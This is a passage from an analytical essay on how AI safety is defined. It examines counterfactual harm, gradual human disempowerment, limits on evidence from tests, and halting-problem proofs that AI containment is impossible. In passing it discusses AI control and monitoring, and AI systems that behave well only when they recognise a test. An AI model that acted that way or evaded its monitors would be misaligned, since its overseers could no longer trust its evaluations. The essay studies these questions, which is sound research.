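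None of these documents implies that everything below its threshold is safe. The laws use their thresholds to determine which risks large developers must assess and disclose, and OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many smaller harms. The thresholds cause problems only when someone uses one as a definition of safety. Even then, an author can resolve the vagueness. By the rule of direction, a proof that no AGI can be safe should use a high threshold, such as OpenAI's or human extinction, and a proof that some AGI can be safe should use a low one, such as two deaths.

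### Compared with what?

An author who has settled on a number still has to explain what it means to cause a catastrophe. We judge whether an action caused something by comparing what happened with what would or could have happened otherwise, and usually more than one comparison is possible.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo. If U measures how well off the patient is, then

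harm = the expected value of max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action)

Taking the maximum with 0 means that a patient who gains from the action does not cancel out one who loses.

In one of their examples, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 die with either treatment. But those who die after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its harm is 0. Of the 200 whom treatment 2 kills, 100 would have recovered without it, so its harm is 100/1,000 = 0.1. A definition that only counts deaths can't distinguish the two treatments, whereas one that refers to causes can.

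The comparison gives a strange result in cases that philosophers call pre-emption, where a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to attack the camp and kill everyone in it. Let U be 1 for a refugee who lives and 0 for one who dies. If the default action is to drop no bombs, the refugees die under the default as well, so the calculated harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0, even though it seems obvious that the drone harmed them.

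Beckers and colleagues define harm by two conditions:

- The person ends up worse off than a default level of utility, d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we change the action. The rebels killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. If we also set the default utility d to 1, because people are entitled to expect that nobody will kill them, the refugees' utility of 0 is below the default, so the drone harmed them.

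The result still depends on d. A commander might argue that the refugees were doomed and set d at 0. Their utility is then no lower than the default, so the same bombing harmed nobody. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about. Richens and colleagues can also count the bombing as harm by extending their measure to follow particular causal paths. Beckers and colleagues reply that this leaves too much freedom in choosing the paths.

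Pre-emption matters for AI because several companies are building similar systems. Suppose one company's AI starts a pandemic on Monday that kills everyone, and a rival's AI would otherwise have started the same pandemic on Tuesday. Under the simple comparison, neither AI caused the catastrophe and both count as safe, because the first only made it happen a day earlier and the second did nothing.

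Measuring harm against a default action creates another problem. On Richens and colleagues' measure, an agent that takes the default action does no harm by definition. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor might follow the clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm by this measure, even though the drug hurt the patient. If the default for an AI is to be off, then switching off an AI that runs a city's water supply also counts as harmless, even if people die of thirst as a result.

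An author could avoid all this by dropping the word "cause" and requiring that no catastrophe happens while the AI is running, but then a chatbot would be unsafe if an asteroid struck the Earth. An author who keeps "cause" needs to state the baseline, and readers who would choose a different baseline may not accept the conclusion.

### Losses without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people's interests fairly well at present largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore have to hire people and sell them things they want, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and represented.

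People can lose their place in the economy and politics without any AI disobeying anyone or seizing power. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff lose out to those that don't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has much less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use one institution to protect their place in another.

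Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of the result. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

If labour's share of GDP fell from 60% by one percentage point a year, it would reach zero after sixty years, though no single year would look like a catastrophe. The laws in California and New York cover only harm from a single incident, so they would not cover this loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk that doesn't come from one agent or one defining event.

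A defender of the negative definition can reply that the final state is a catastrophe, whatever led to it, and Kulveit and colleagues do call it an existential catastrophe. A definition that counts terrible states as well as terrible events would include it. But that definition would still count each AI as safe if no single AI caused the catastrophe. If a million companies each replace a few workers with an AI, for example, removing any one of these AIs would change almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. To cover this case, a definition of safety has to apply to all the AI systems together.

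Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks events are unlikely to go this way. He objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and answer that people may notice what is happening and still fail to coordinate, because pressure in one institution spreads to the others.

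Jedlička may well be right about the probability, but one possible case, however unlikely, is enough to show that a definition of safety leaves something out.

### A record without failures

The usual evidence that an AI does not cause catastrophes is that it hasn't caused one yet. Suppose an AI has completed 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If it fails each trial with probability p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.001. A higher failure rate would make the record even less likely, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

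This isn't much reassurance, because if people use the AI a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. *Affirmative safety* suggests, as an illustration, that regulators might limit the risk of AI systems widely escaping human control to 1 in 100,000. To support that limit with trials alone, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Nobody could run that many if each trial were a full real-world deployment.

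Even the figure of 0.1% depends on the trials being independent. If the 3,000 trials are 100 small variations of each of 30 scenarios, and all the variations of a scenario succeed or fail together, then there are effectively only 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%.

The figure also applies only to the conditions of the test. *Affirmative safety* cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A system that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass all 3,000 trials and still fail in use. The paper also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The shuttle's seals had worn unexpectedly on earlier flights that returned safely. Feynman pointed out that, while nobody fully understood the wear, those returns did not guarantee that later flights would be safe.

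The record contains almost no information about the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that humans have not gone extinct.

These limits concern evidence, though, and they apply to a positive definition too. If an AI kept people well in 3,000 independent trials, we could still conclude only that it fails at most about 0.1% of the time. One practical advantage of a positive standard is that it might give some warning. A measure of how people are doing might fall from 80 to 75 to 70 before a disaster, while the number of catastrophes stays at zero until the disaster happens.

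*Affirmative safety* proposes requiring developers to show that risks are below a regulator's limits, using evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training. This is compatible with a negative definition of safety, since a developer can give positive evidence that something will not happen.

### Prohibitions in program verification

Computer scientists who prove programs correct have relied on negative requirements for decades. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program's run, the endless sequence of states it passes through. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and every violation shows up after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can show a violation of it, because the good thing may still happen later.

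For a lift, "the doors never open between floors" is a safety property, and "every call eventually brings the lift" is a liveness property. A lift without power can satisfy the first property forever, but it violates the second because it never arrives. "Good" and "bad" have no moral meaning here, so "the lift never moves" is a safety property and "the lift eventually crushes somebody" is a liveness property.

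In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose that at each step an AI assistant waits, its operator approves a payment, or the assistant makes the payment. Let P be the requirement that the operator eventually approves and the assistant never pays before then.

- If the assistant pays at step 2 without approval, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. So P is not a liveness property.
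- If the assistant waits forever and the operator never approves, the run violates P, but after any finite number of steps the approval could still have come. So P is not a safety property.
- P is the intersection of "no payment before approval", which is a safety property, and "approval eventually comes", which is a liveness property.

In the general proof, P is any property. Let S be the set of runs in which every finite beginning can continue into a run that satisfies P, and let L be the set of runs that satisfy P or are outside S. S is a safety property because any run outside S has a finite beginning that can't continue into a run that satisfies P, so every run with that beginning is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can continue into a run in L. If the beginning can continue into a run that satisfies P, that run is in L, and if it can't, all its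 continuations are outside S and therefore in L. Every run that satisfies P is in S, so the runs in both S and L are exactly those that satisfy P.

The theorem makes the complaint about the switched-off machine precise. Prohibitions cover only the safety part of a requirement, so people who also want something to happen have to state the liveness part separately. But the theorem also supports the defence, because it shows that we can always separate the safety part and work on it alone.

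A monitor can check prohibitions on finite runs. For example, a program that monitors the assistant can detect the first payment made without approval, and can block it if the bank holds each payment until the program clears it. But no program can detect that an approval will never come. People often get around this by setting a deadline, such as "approval comes within 24 hours", because a program can detect when the deadline has passed without approval.

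Whether "does not cause catastrophe" is a safety property in Lamport's sense depends on how we define its terms. "No incident kills more than 50 people" is a safety property, because the 51st death in an incident violates it. By then it is too late to prevent the catastrophe, so a useful monitor has to enforce prohibitions on earlier steps, such as a ban on releasing chlorine while people are in the building.

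"People never lose their influence permanently" is not a safety property, because no finite run can refute it. However long people have been without influence, they might still regain it. A monitor could detect gradual disempowerment only if we replaced "permanently" with something like "for twenty years". The word "cause" is another obstacle, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A monitor that records only what happened would need a causal model to determine that.

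### Agreement about the worst outcomes

Another argument for negative definitions is that people agree more about the worst outcomes than about the best. *Affirmative safety* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a joint statement about the risk of extinction, and that 28 countries acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm at a summit in 2023. The same governments would probably not agree on a description of the best possible future.

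People agree less about harms short of extinction, as the gap between 50 deaths and thousands shows. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares SB 1047, a California bill mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses, with a 2022 White House blueprint that also covered discrimination. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang also recalls that Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether it is not existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs. People who agree about the worst outcome for humanity may still disagree about which harms to individuals a definition of safety should cover.

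Wang thinks a loosely defined word helps different groups work together, because each can interpret it in its own way. That is useful in a negotiation, but in a proof everyone must interpret the word the same way.

### Where a negative definition works

A negative definition works best in impossibility proofs, where a lenient standard is enough. Few standards are more lenient than "does not kill everyone", and an author who uses it never has to define wellbeing. Choosing extinction as the catastrophe also removes most of the vagueness, because extinction has far fewer borderline cases than "thousands" of deaths. The author still has to choose a baseline for "cause", and should choose one under which the AI counts as causing as little as possible.

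Negative definitions also work well in laws requiring companies to report incidents, in programs that block particular actions, and in agreements between governments that share few other values. Each of these needs a clear boundary, and people can handle what it leaves out by other means.

Definitions of safety as the absence of catastrophe work badly in a proof that some AGI can be safe, because the proof might be about a machine that keeps its patients sedated or one that helps make voters irrelevant. They also don't help an engineer choose between two designs that both avoid catastrophe, and they are a poor guide to what an AI should aim for. An AI whose only goal was to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible might do nothing, or it might lock everybody indoors. To rule out both, its designers would have to specify what should go well in people's lives as well as what must never happen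 to them.

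## How far do impossibility proofs depend on their definitions?

A proof that no AGI can be safe needs definitions of "AGI" and "safe" that are easy to meet. We can check whether a published impossibility proof has such definitions by changing one clause of a definition and seeing whether the proof still works. Several recent proofs about AI are precise enough for this test, and all of them adapt Alan Turing's 1930s argument about whether programs ever stop.

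### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, and one that counts upwards forever does not. Other programs are harder to classify. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A program that searches for an exception and stops when it finds one halts only if the conjecture is false.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts. Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. Suppose some algorithm H did. We could then write a program D that takes another program's code as input and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own code. D runs forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". When we give D its own code, H's output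 about D is therefore wrong.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up the entry for her own book and does the opposite of what it states.

### Safe, trusted and as able as a human

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use the same trick to prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

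- *Safe*: the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- *Trusted*: people assume that the system is safe.
- *AGI*: whenever a human can provably solve an instance of a task, the system solves that instance with a probability above zero.

One of their tasks is to determine whether a program halts on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G that contains its own code and works as follows: run A on the code of G, and if A answers "G always halts", run forever. Otherwise, stop. The proof then has five steps:

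1. If A answered "G always halts", G would run forever, and A's claim would be false.
2. A is safe, so it does not give that answer.
3. G therefore stops as soon as A has answered, so G always halts.
4. Anyone who trusts A accepts that A is safe, and can use steps 1 to 3 to prove that G always halts.
5. A never gives this answer, so it fails on an instance that a human can provably solve. A is therefore not an AGI.

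Step 4 depends on trust. If A is safe but people have no reason to assume so, G still halts, though they can't use this argument to prove it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a safe AGI that nobody trusts, or a trusted AGI that is sometimes wrong.

The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. G's input is now a program P together with a record T of a possible run of A on P. G checks that A could have taken every step in T. If so, and if T ends with A declaring that P always halts, G runs P on the input (P, T) and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise G stops at once. If A is safe, P halts whenever G runs it, so G always halts. But suppose that A could declare that G always halts, and that T records such a run. Given its own code and T, G would run itself on the same input over and over without end. A's declaration would be false, so a safe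 A never makes it.

Panigrahy and Sharan also apply the argument to planning and to finding a path through a finite network. For finite problems, the argument limits how quickly a safe A can answer. They construct a program that halts only if A answers that it will not halt within T steps. If T is a million, a safe A must run for nearly a million steps before it can truthfully give that answer, but someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will not halt within T steps.

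### Which clauses carry the proof

An AI that has correctly classified a billion programs but answers "don't know" about G isn't an AGI by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition. It could still be one under OpenAI's Charter or on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of tasks, since neither requires an AI to judge programs written to contradict it.

People can fail the "every instance" clause too. Suppose a program shows Alice its own code, gives her an hour to say whether it always halts, and runs forever if she answers yes. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't answer yes, so the program halts, and Bob, who trusts her, can prove it. Alice therefore fails the definition of AGI, although Bob may be no cleverer. The definition compares a system with whichever human is best placed to solve each instance, who is never the person the program contradicts. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans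 reason better than machines in general, and they distinguish their theorem from an older argument for that claim by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety is also strict, because a single false claim, even a trivial one, makes a system unsafe. (In another respect it is very lenient, since an AI that gives accurate instructions for making nerve gas counts as safe.) The rule of direction calls for lenient definitions here, but theirs don't count a system as AGI if it fails on one self-referential program, or as safe if it is wrong about one program in a billion. The theorem therefore does not carry over to looser definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that more relaxed interpretations could still be compatible with each other, and that a system covered by the theorem could solve a vast number of interesting instances.

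One clause requires a system only to solve an instance with a probability above zero, so one right answer in a trillion attempts would be enough. This leniency strengthens the impossibility result, because the theorem rules out even systems that succeed that rarely.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a later version of Panigrahy and Sharan's paper, replaces "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". It also defines trust relative to a particular set of people. The main argument is the same, but readers of the new title are much less likely to conclude that AGI must be dangerous.

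### A calibrated version

Never being wrong is a strict requirement, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that only has to be calibrated. If, for a given program, it answers "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same applies to the answer "does not halt".

The new program G runs A on G's own code many times and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. If A answers "halts" more than half the time, G runs forever, and if less than half the time, G stops. The sampling identifies the right case with probability at least 0.99. If A answers "halts" exactly half the time, G will probably sample forever.

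| How often A answers "halts" | G's chance of halting | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| Never | At least 0.99 | Nothing |

Only the last row is consistent, so a calibrated A never answers "halts" about a program that almost certainly halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always answer "don't know", which goes slightly beyond what these cases show. A could also answer "does not halt" a fifth of the time, because G's chance of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.2. A would still never give the right answer, so it would not be an AGI by their definition.

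Panigrahy and Sharan's calibration requirement is stricter than the usual one because it applies to each program separately. We normally call a weather forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70% of all the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, even if she is badly wrong about individual days.

A system can also fail the calibration requirement by abstaining. Suppose a system A is given a program that is certain to halt, and answers "halts" half the time and "don't know" the other half. A never makes a false claim, so it is safe by the original definition. But it isn't calibrated, because it answers "halts" with probability 0.5 and the program halts with probability 1.

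A more natural way to relax the original definition would be to require that any answer A gives is at least 99% likely to be right. A could then answer "halts" about G in 30% of runs and "don't know" in the rest. G would halt with probability at least 0.99, so the answer would meet the standard. A would then solve the instance with probability above zero, so G would no longer show that A is not an AGI.

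### Deciding whether a program harms people

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives a proof about harm instead of false claims. The paper received wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. It defines a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and then acts on the world according to the output. R must be able to simulate any other program. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise.

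No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. T can't hurt anyone while it is cut off, so the new program harms people exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that could always detect harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

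For example, suppose T searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and the new program releases a poison if and only if the conjecture is false. An algorithm that always judged harm correctly would have to settle the conjecture. A guard who only wants to keep people alive has a much easier task, because she can refuse to run the program.

Under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, a containment strategy fails if it blocks a harmless program. Without that condition, containment is trivial, because a guard can block everything. That would be useless, but a guard could instead run only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. It would never run a harmful program, though it would block some harmless ones. How useful it would be depends on how many useful programs have proofs that somebody can find, which the theorem doesn't address.

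The definition also doesn't match the proof, because it refers to a *reason to predict* harm, while the proof is about harm itself. Nobody has proved that the search will ever find an exception, so a strategy that let the program run might satisfy the wording of the definition and still kill people if the search found one.

### Rice's theorem

The argument doesn't depend on anything special about harm. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. "Behaviour" here means which output, if any, the program gives for each input, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

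*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), applies this theorem to AGI. He assumes that an AGI can modify itself without restriction and is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory. He lets safety be any non-trivial property of behaviour.

His proof of Rice's theorem first assumes that a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe. Let q be some safe program. For any program M and input w, write a program N that, given any input y, first runs M on w and then, if M halts, runs q on y. If M halts on w, N behaves exactly like q, so it is safe. If M never halts on w, N never gives any output, so it is unsafe. An algorithm that decides whether N is safe would therefore also decide whether M halts on w. If a program that never gives any output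 counts as safe instead, the same argument works with "safe" and "unsafe" exchanged.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's code, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting. It also treats two programs as identical if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, even if one uses far more electricity. The theorem as it stands therefore does not cover Habli's definition of safety, which depends on how people use a system.

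Letting "safety" be any non-trivial property of behaviour strengthens an impossibility proof, because the result then holds for every such property. Turing-completeness is also a broad condition, which many spreadsheet programs meet. A theorem this general shows that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but it can't show that no AGI is safe.

### All programs and one program

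Consider two claims about algorithms that judge safety:

- For every algorithm, there is some program that it fails to judge correctly.
- There is some program that every algorithm fails to judge correctly.

Turing's and Rice's theorems establish that no algorithm can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. But the safety of a single program is never undecidable in Turing's sense. Any particular program is either safe or unsafe, so one of two trivial algorithms, "always answer safe" or "always answer unsafe", is right about it, even if we may not know which.

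*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, no algorithm can check every program, but engineers have proved that an operating system is correctly implemented.

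Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a better reason for pessimism about individual programs. If a consistent system of axioms includes arithmetic, and a computer could list its axioms, then some true statements can't be proved in it. Gumbau Mezquita infers that some AIs may be safe without our being able to prove it in a given system. But an engineer can write a program so that its safety can be proved, instead of picking one at random and then looking for a proof. Gumbau Mezquita also says that his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that how a particular system behaves is an empirical question.

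Alfonseca and colleagues expect this objection, and assume that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs. This makes their argument stronger than CSER's analogy suggests. If one fixed machine runs whatever program it receives and then does something harmful, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the machine will cause harm. But a machine that can run any program won't necessarily act on the result. A computer could be able to simulate every program but have a small lamp as its only output, so its calculations could only switch on the lamp.

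CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that problems such as epidemics and climate change require unrestricted programming languages and inputs as complex as the world. They may be right that an AI working on these problems would need a powerful language, but engineers can write simple programs in a powerful language and prove things about those programs.

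In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider concludes from these results that complete control of AGI is impossible. She also repeats Yampolskiy's argument about the order to disobey. She uses "complete control" to mean being able to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it always meets safety requirements. But we may be able to ensure that an AI meets safety requirements without being able to predict everything it will do. For example, nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can prove that it makes only legal moves.

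*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to conclude that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. Even if they are, some things about them may still be predictable.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

An AI that passes a safety check today may rewrite itself tomorrow. Gumbau Mezquita represents this as a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He assumes three things about the rule:

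- How the next version behaves depends only on how the current version behaves, and not on how somebody wrote its code.
- The program that never gives any output is unsafe, and so is its next version.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

He uses Rice's theorem again to prove that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its next version will keep the same status, safe or unsafe. By the first assumption, keeping the same status is a property of a program's behaviour. This property is non-trivial, because the silent program has it and the safe program with an unsafe next version does not, so it is undecidable.

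Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule deletes every output except the one for input 0, so the next version is never safe. If we know that the current version is safe, we also know that its safety status will change. The only undecidable question is whether the current version is safe, and in his conclusion he assumes we already know that.

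The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 when given 0. Under a different rule, the next version, when given 0, runs the current version on input 1. It outputs 0 if that run halts and otherwise outputs nothing, so it is safe only if the current version halts on input 1. No algorithm can decide this in every case, even when we know that the current version is safe. So for some ways of self-modifying, nobody can check every change in advance, but we can't assume that an AGI would use one of them.

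Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he regards as narrow AI. But an AI might learn a new language every year and still pass every output through the same fixed filter. Its behaviour would keep changing, but a proof about the filter would cover every version. He accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if the rule permits only a small, fixed set of changes, but says the system would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. The AI with the filter would not be an AGI by his definition, which requires unrestricted self-modification. It might still do everything on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, which does not include redesigning itself.

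He argues that supervision by a second AI would not help, because anything able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI and would need its own supervisor. This is plausible if auditing means working out everything the first AI might do. But a supervisor that only blocks certain outputs can be far simpler than the system it supervises, just as a simple cash machine can enforce a daily withdrawal limit on intelligent customers. His proof also assumes that the supervisors modify themselves, but nobody has to build them that way.

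Another of his theorems shows that if a verifier judges a system only by its responses to finitely many inputs, there is always a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all the others. This limits testing, but a verifier can also read the code. For example, anyone who reads a short program that ignores its input and prints "I am not dangerous" can tell what it does on every input.

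### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check every AI, and propose building only AIs that we can check. They would start from a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They would also require every system to halt.

Their simplest example is an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations and then stops. They assume there is already a "judge" function that returns true if the network's output is acceptable for a given input. If each input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, because an algorithm can run the network on each input and apply the judge. For 20 bits, that takes about a million runs. For 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of text,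 nobody could finish the calculation, because there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to apply the judge while the AI is running. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a standard output that the judge accepts. For instance, the judge for a program that recommends drug doses might accept any dose up to 50 mg, as well as the standard output "ask a doctor". The system then never recommends more than 50 mg, whatever the network calculates. This only works if the network halts, because otherwise the judge has no output to assess.

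The guarantee depends on how good the judge is. For example, a dose of 40 mg could kill a patient who is allergic to the drug, or one who takes it every hour because each recommendation passed separately. Melo and colleagues recognise that writing the judge is the hard part, and that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. They also warn that putting a network in a loop, as developers of AI agents do, can remove the guarantee that it halts, and they suggest limiting the total number of steps.

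They also suggest making the AI stop by giving it a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward. This is guaranteed to work only if the AI actually maximises reward minus penalty. Their paper is about systems that may not pursue the objective their designers gave them, so a step limit built into the system is safer.

They also claim that if we can always decide whether a system halts, we can decide its other properties. This is true only if the length of the inputs is limited, as it is in their example. For any program T, consider a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and prints a dangerous message if T has halted by then and "OK" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input. It prints the dangerous message for some n if and only if T halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether such programs are safe would solve the halting problem.

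Gumbau Mezquita answers the proposal differently. He agrees that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. But an AGI that modifies itself might turn into a different finite system, so he thinks a useful guarantee has to cover every system it might become. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine for every sentence of first-order logic whether it is true in all finite structures. If the structures represent possible hardware and the sentences state safety requirements, no algorithm can check every requirement against all possible finite hardware.

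Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a universal checker of finite machines, but Melo and colleagues don't need one. The theorem applies only if there is no upper limit on size, and engineers can set one. If the AI can never use more than a terabyte of memory, it has an enormous but finite number of possible configurations, so the question is decidable.

Gumbau Mezquita's better reply is that checking even a single finite system can take impossibly long in the worst case. He compares this to chess, which has finitely many positions but far too many to search. The reply counts against exhaustive search, which Melo and colleagues also consider impractical, but not against a filter or a design whose proof is short. Whether a useful AGI could have such a design depends on engineering and on whether anyone can write the judge.

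The table lists the definitions behind each result and a change after which its conclusion no longer follows.

| Result | Which machines | What "safe" means | What it proves | Change that removes the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahy and Sharan, exact version | Those that solve every instance a human can provably solve | Never makes a false claim | No such machine is both safe and trusted | Require only most instances, or allow rare mistakes |
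| Panigrahy and Sharan, calibrated version | The same | For each program, answers "halts" about as often as the program halts | No such machine is both calibrated and trusted | Require only that each answer is 99% likely to be right |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Those that can simulate any program and can harm people | Somebody can block every harmful action and allow every harmless one | No algorithm judges harm correctly for every program and input | Let the guard block some harmless actions |
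| Gumbau Mezquita, fixed systems | Turing-complete ones | Any non-trivial property of behaviour | No algorithm decides the safety of every program | Ask about one program, or let the checker leave some cases open |
| Gumbau Mezquita, changing systems | Those that modify themselves without restriction | The same | No algorithm decides for every program whether its status will stay the same | Permit only changes that provably preserve safety |
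| Melo and colleagues | Those that always halt, with inputs of fixed length | Every output satisfies the judge | An algorithm can decide whether such a machine is safe | Allow inputs of any length |

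## Can "preserves wellbeing" be given a definite meaning?

Somebody has to choose the standard by which Melo and colleagues' judge function accepts an output. One candidate is a positive definition, under which an AI is safe if it preserves people's wellbeing. Because this definition specifies what to protect, it rules out the hospital AI that keeps its patients sedated, as well as slow losses of wellbeing, such as those that gradual disempowerment could bring. But "preserves" and "wellbeing" each have several meanings, and people care a great deal about the differences.

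### Safety as things going right

Safety researchers have tried a positive definition before. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish specialist in industrial safety, noticed that organisations measure safety by counting failures. An airline investigates its accidents and near misses but rarely asks why thousands of other flights went well. In the Flight Safety Foundation's account of his distinction, Safety-I is the condition in which the number of adverse outcomes is as low as possible, and Safety-II is the one in which the number of successful outcomes is as high as possible. Hollnagel also describes Safety-II as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. He wants managers to learn from successes as well as errors. For example, they could study how the staff of a hospital ward that was short of a nurse rearranged their rounds so that every patient still got the right drugs.

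If the number of flights is fixed and each one either succeeds or fails, the two definitions agree, because the most successes means the fewest failures. They can disagree when the number changes. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations a year and 100 go wrong, which leaves 9,900 successes. If it turned away difficult cases, it would perform 9,000 operations and 10 would go wrong, which would leave 8,990 successes. Under Safety-I the hospital is safer if it turns the difficult cases away, but under Safety-II it is safer if it treats them. Treating them may be right, since patients who are turned away may suffer too. But under Safety-II, an AI company could make its model count as safer just by running more copies of it.

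Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Routledge, the publisher of Hollnagel's book on the subject, describes the aim as "intended and acceptable outcomes", but people can disagree about which outcomes are acceptable.

Other safety researchers have objected for different reasons. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argues that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, Hollnagel is contrasting Safety-II with a practice that hardly exists, though his positive definition could still be a good one. Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, claims that Safety-II cannot exist as a concept because resilience is a by-product of other things and not a property of a system. This argument is too weak, because health is also a by-product of many processes in the body, and doctors still find the concept useful. Cooper's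 more damaging complaint is that no peer-reviewed evidence shows that this school of thought has had any effect on safety at work.

### Mara and her assistant

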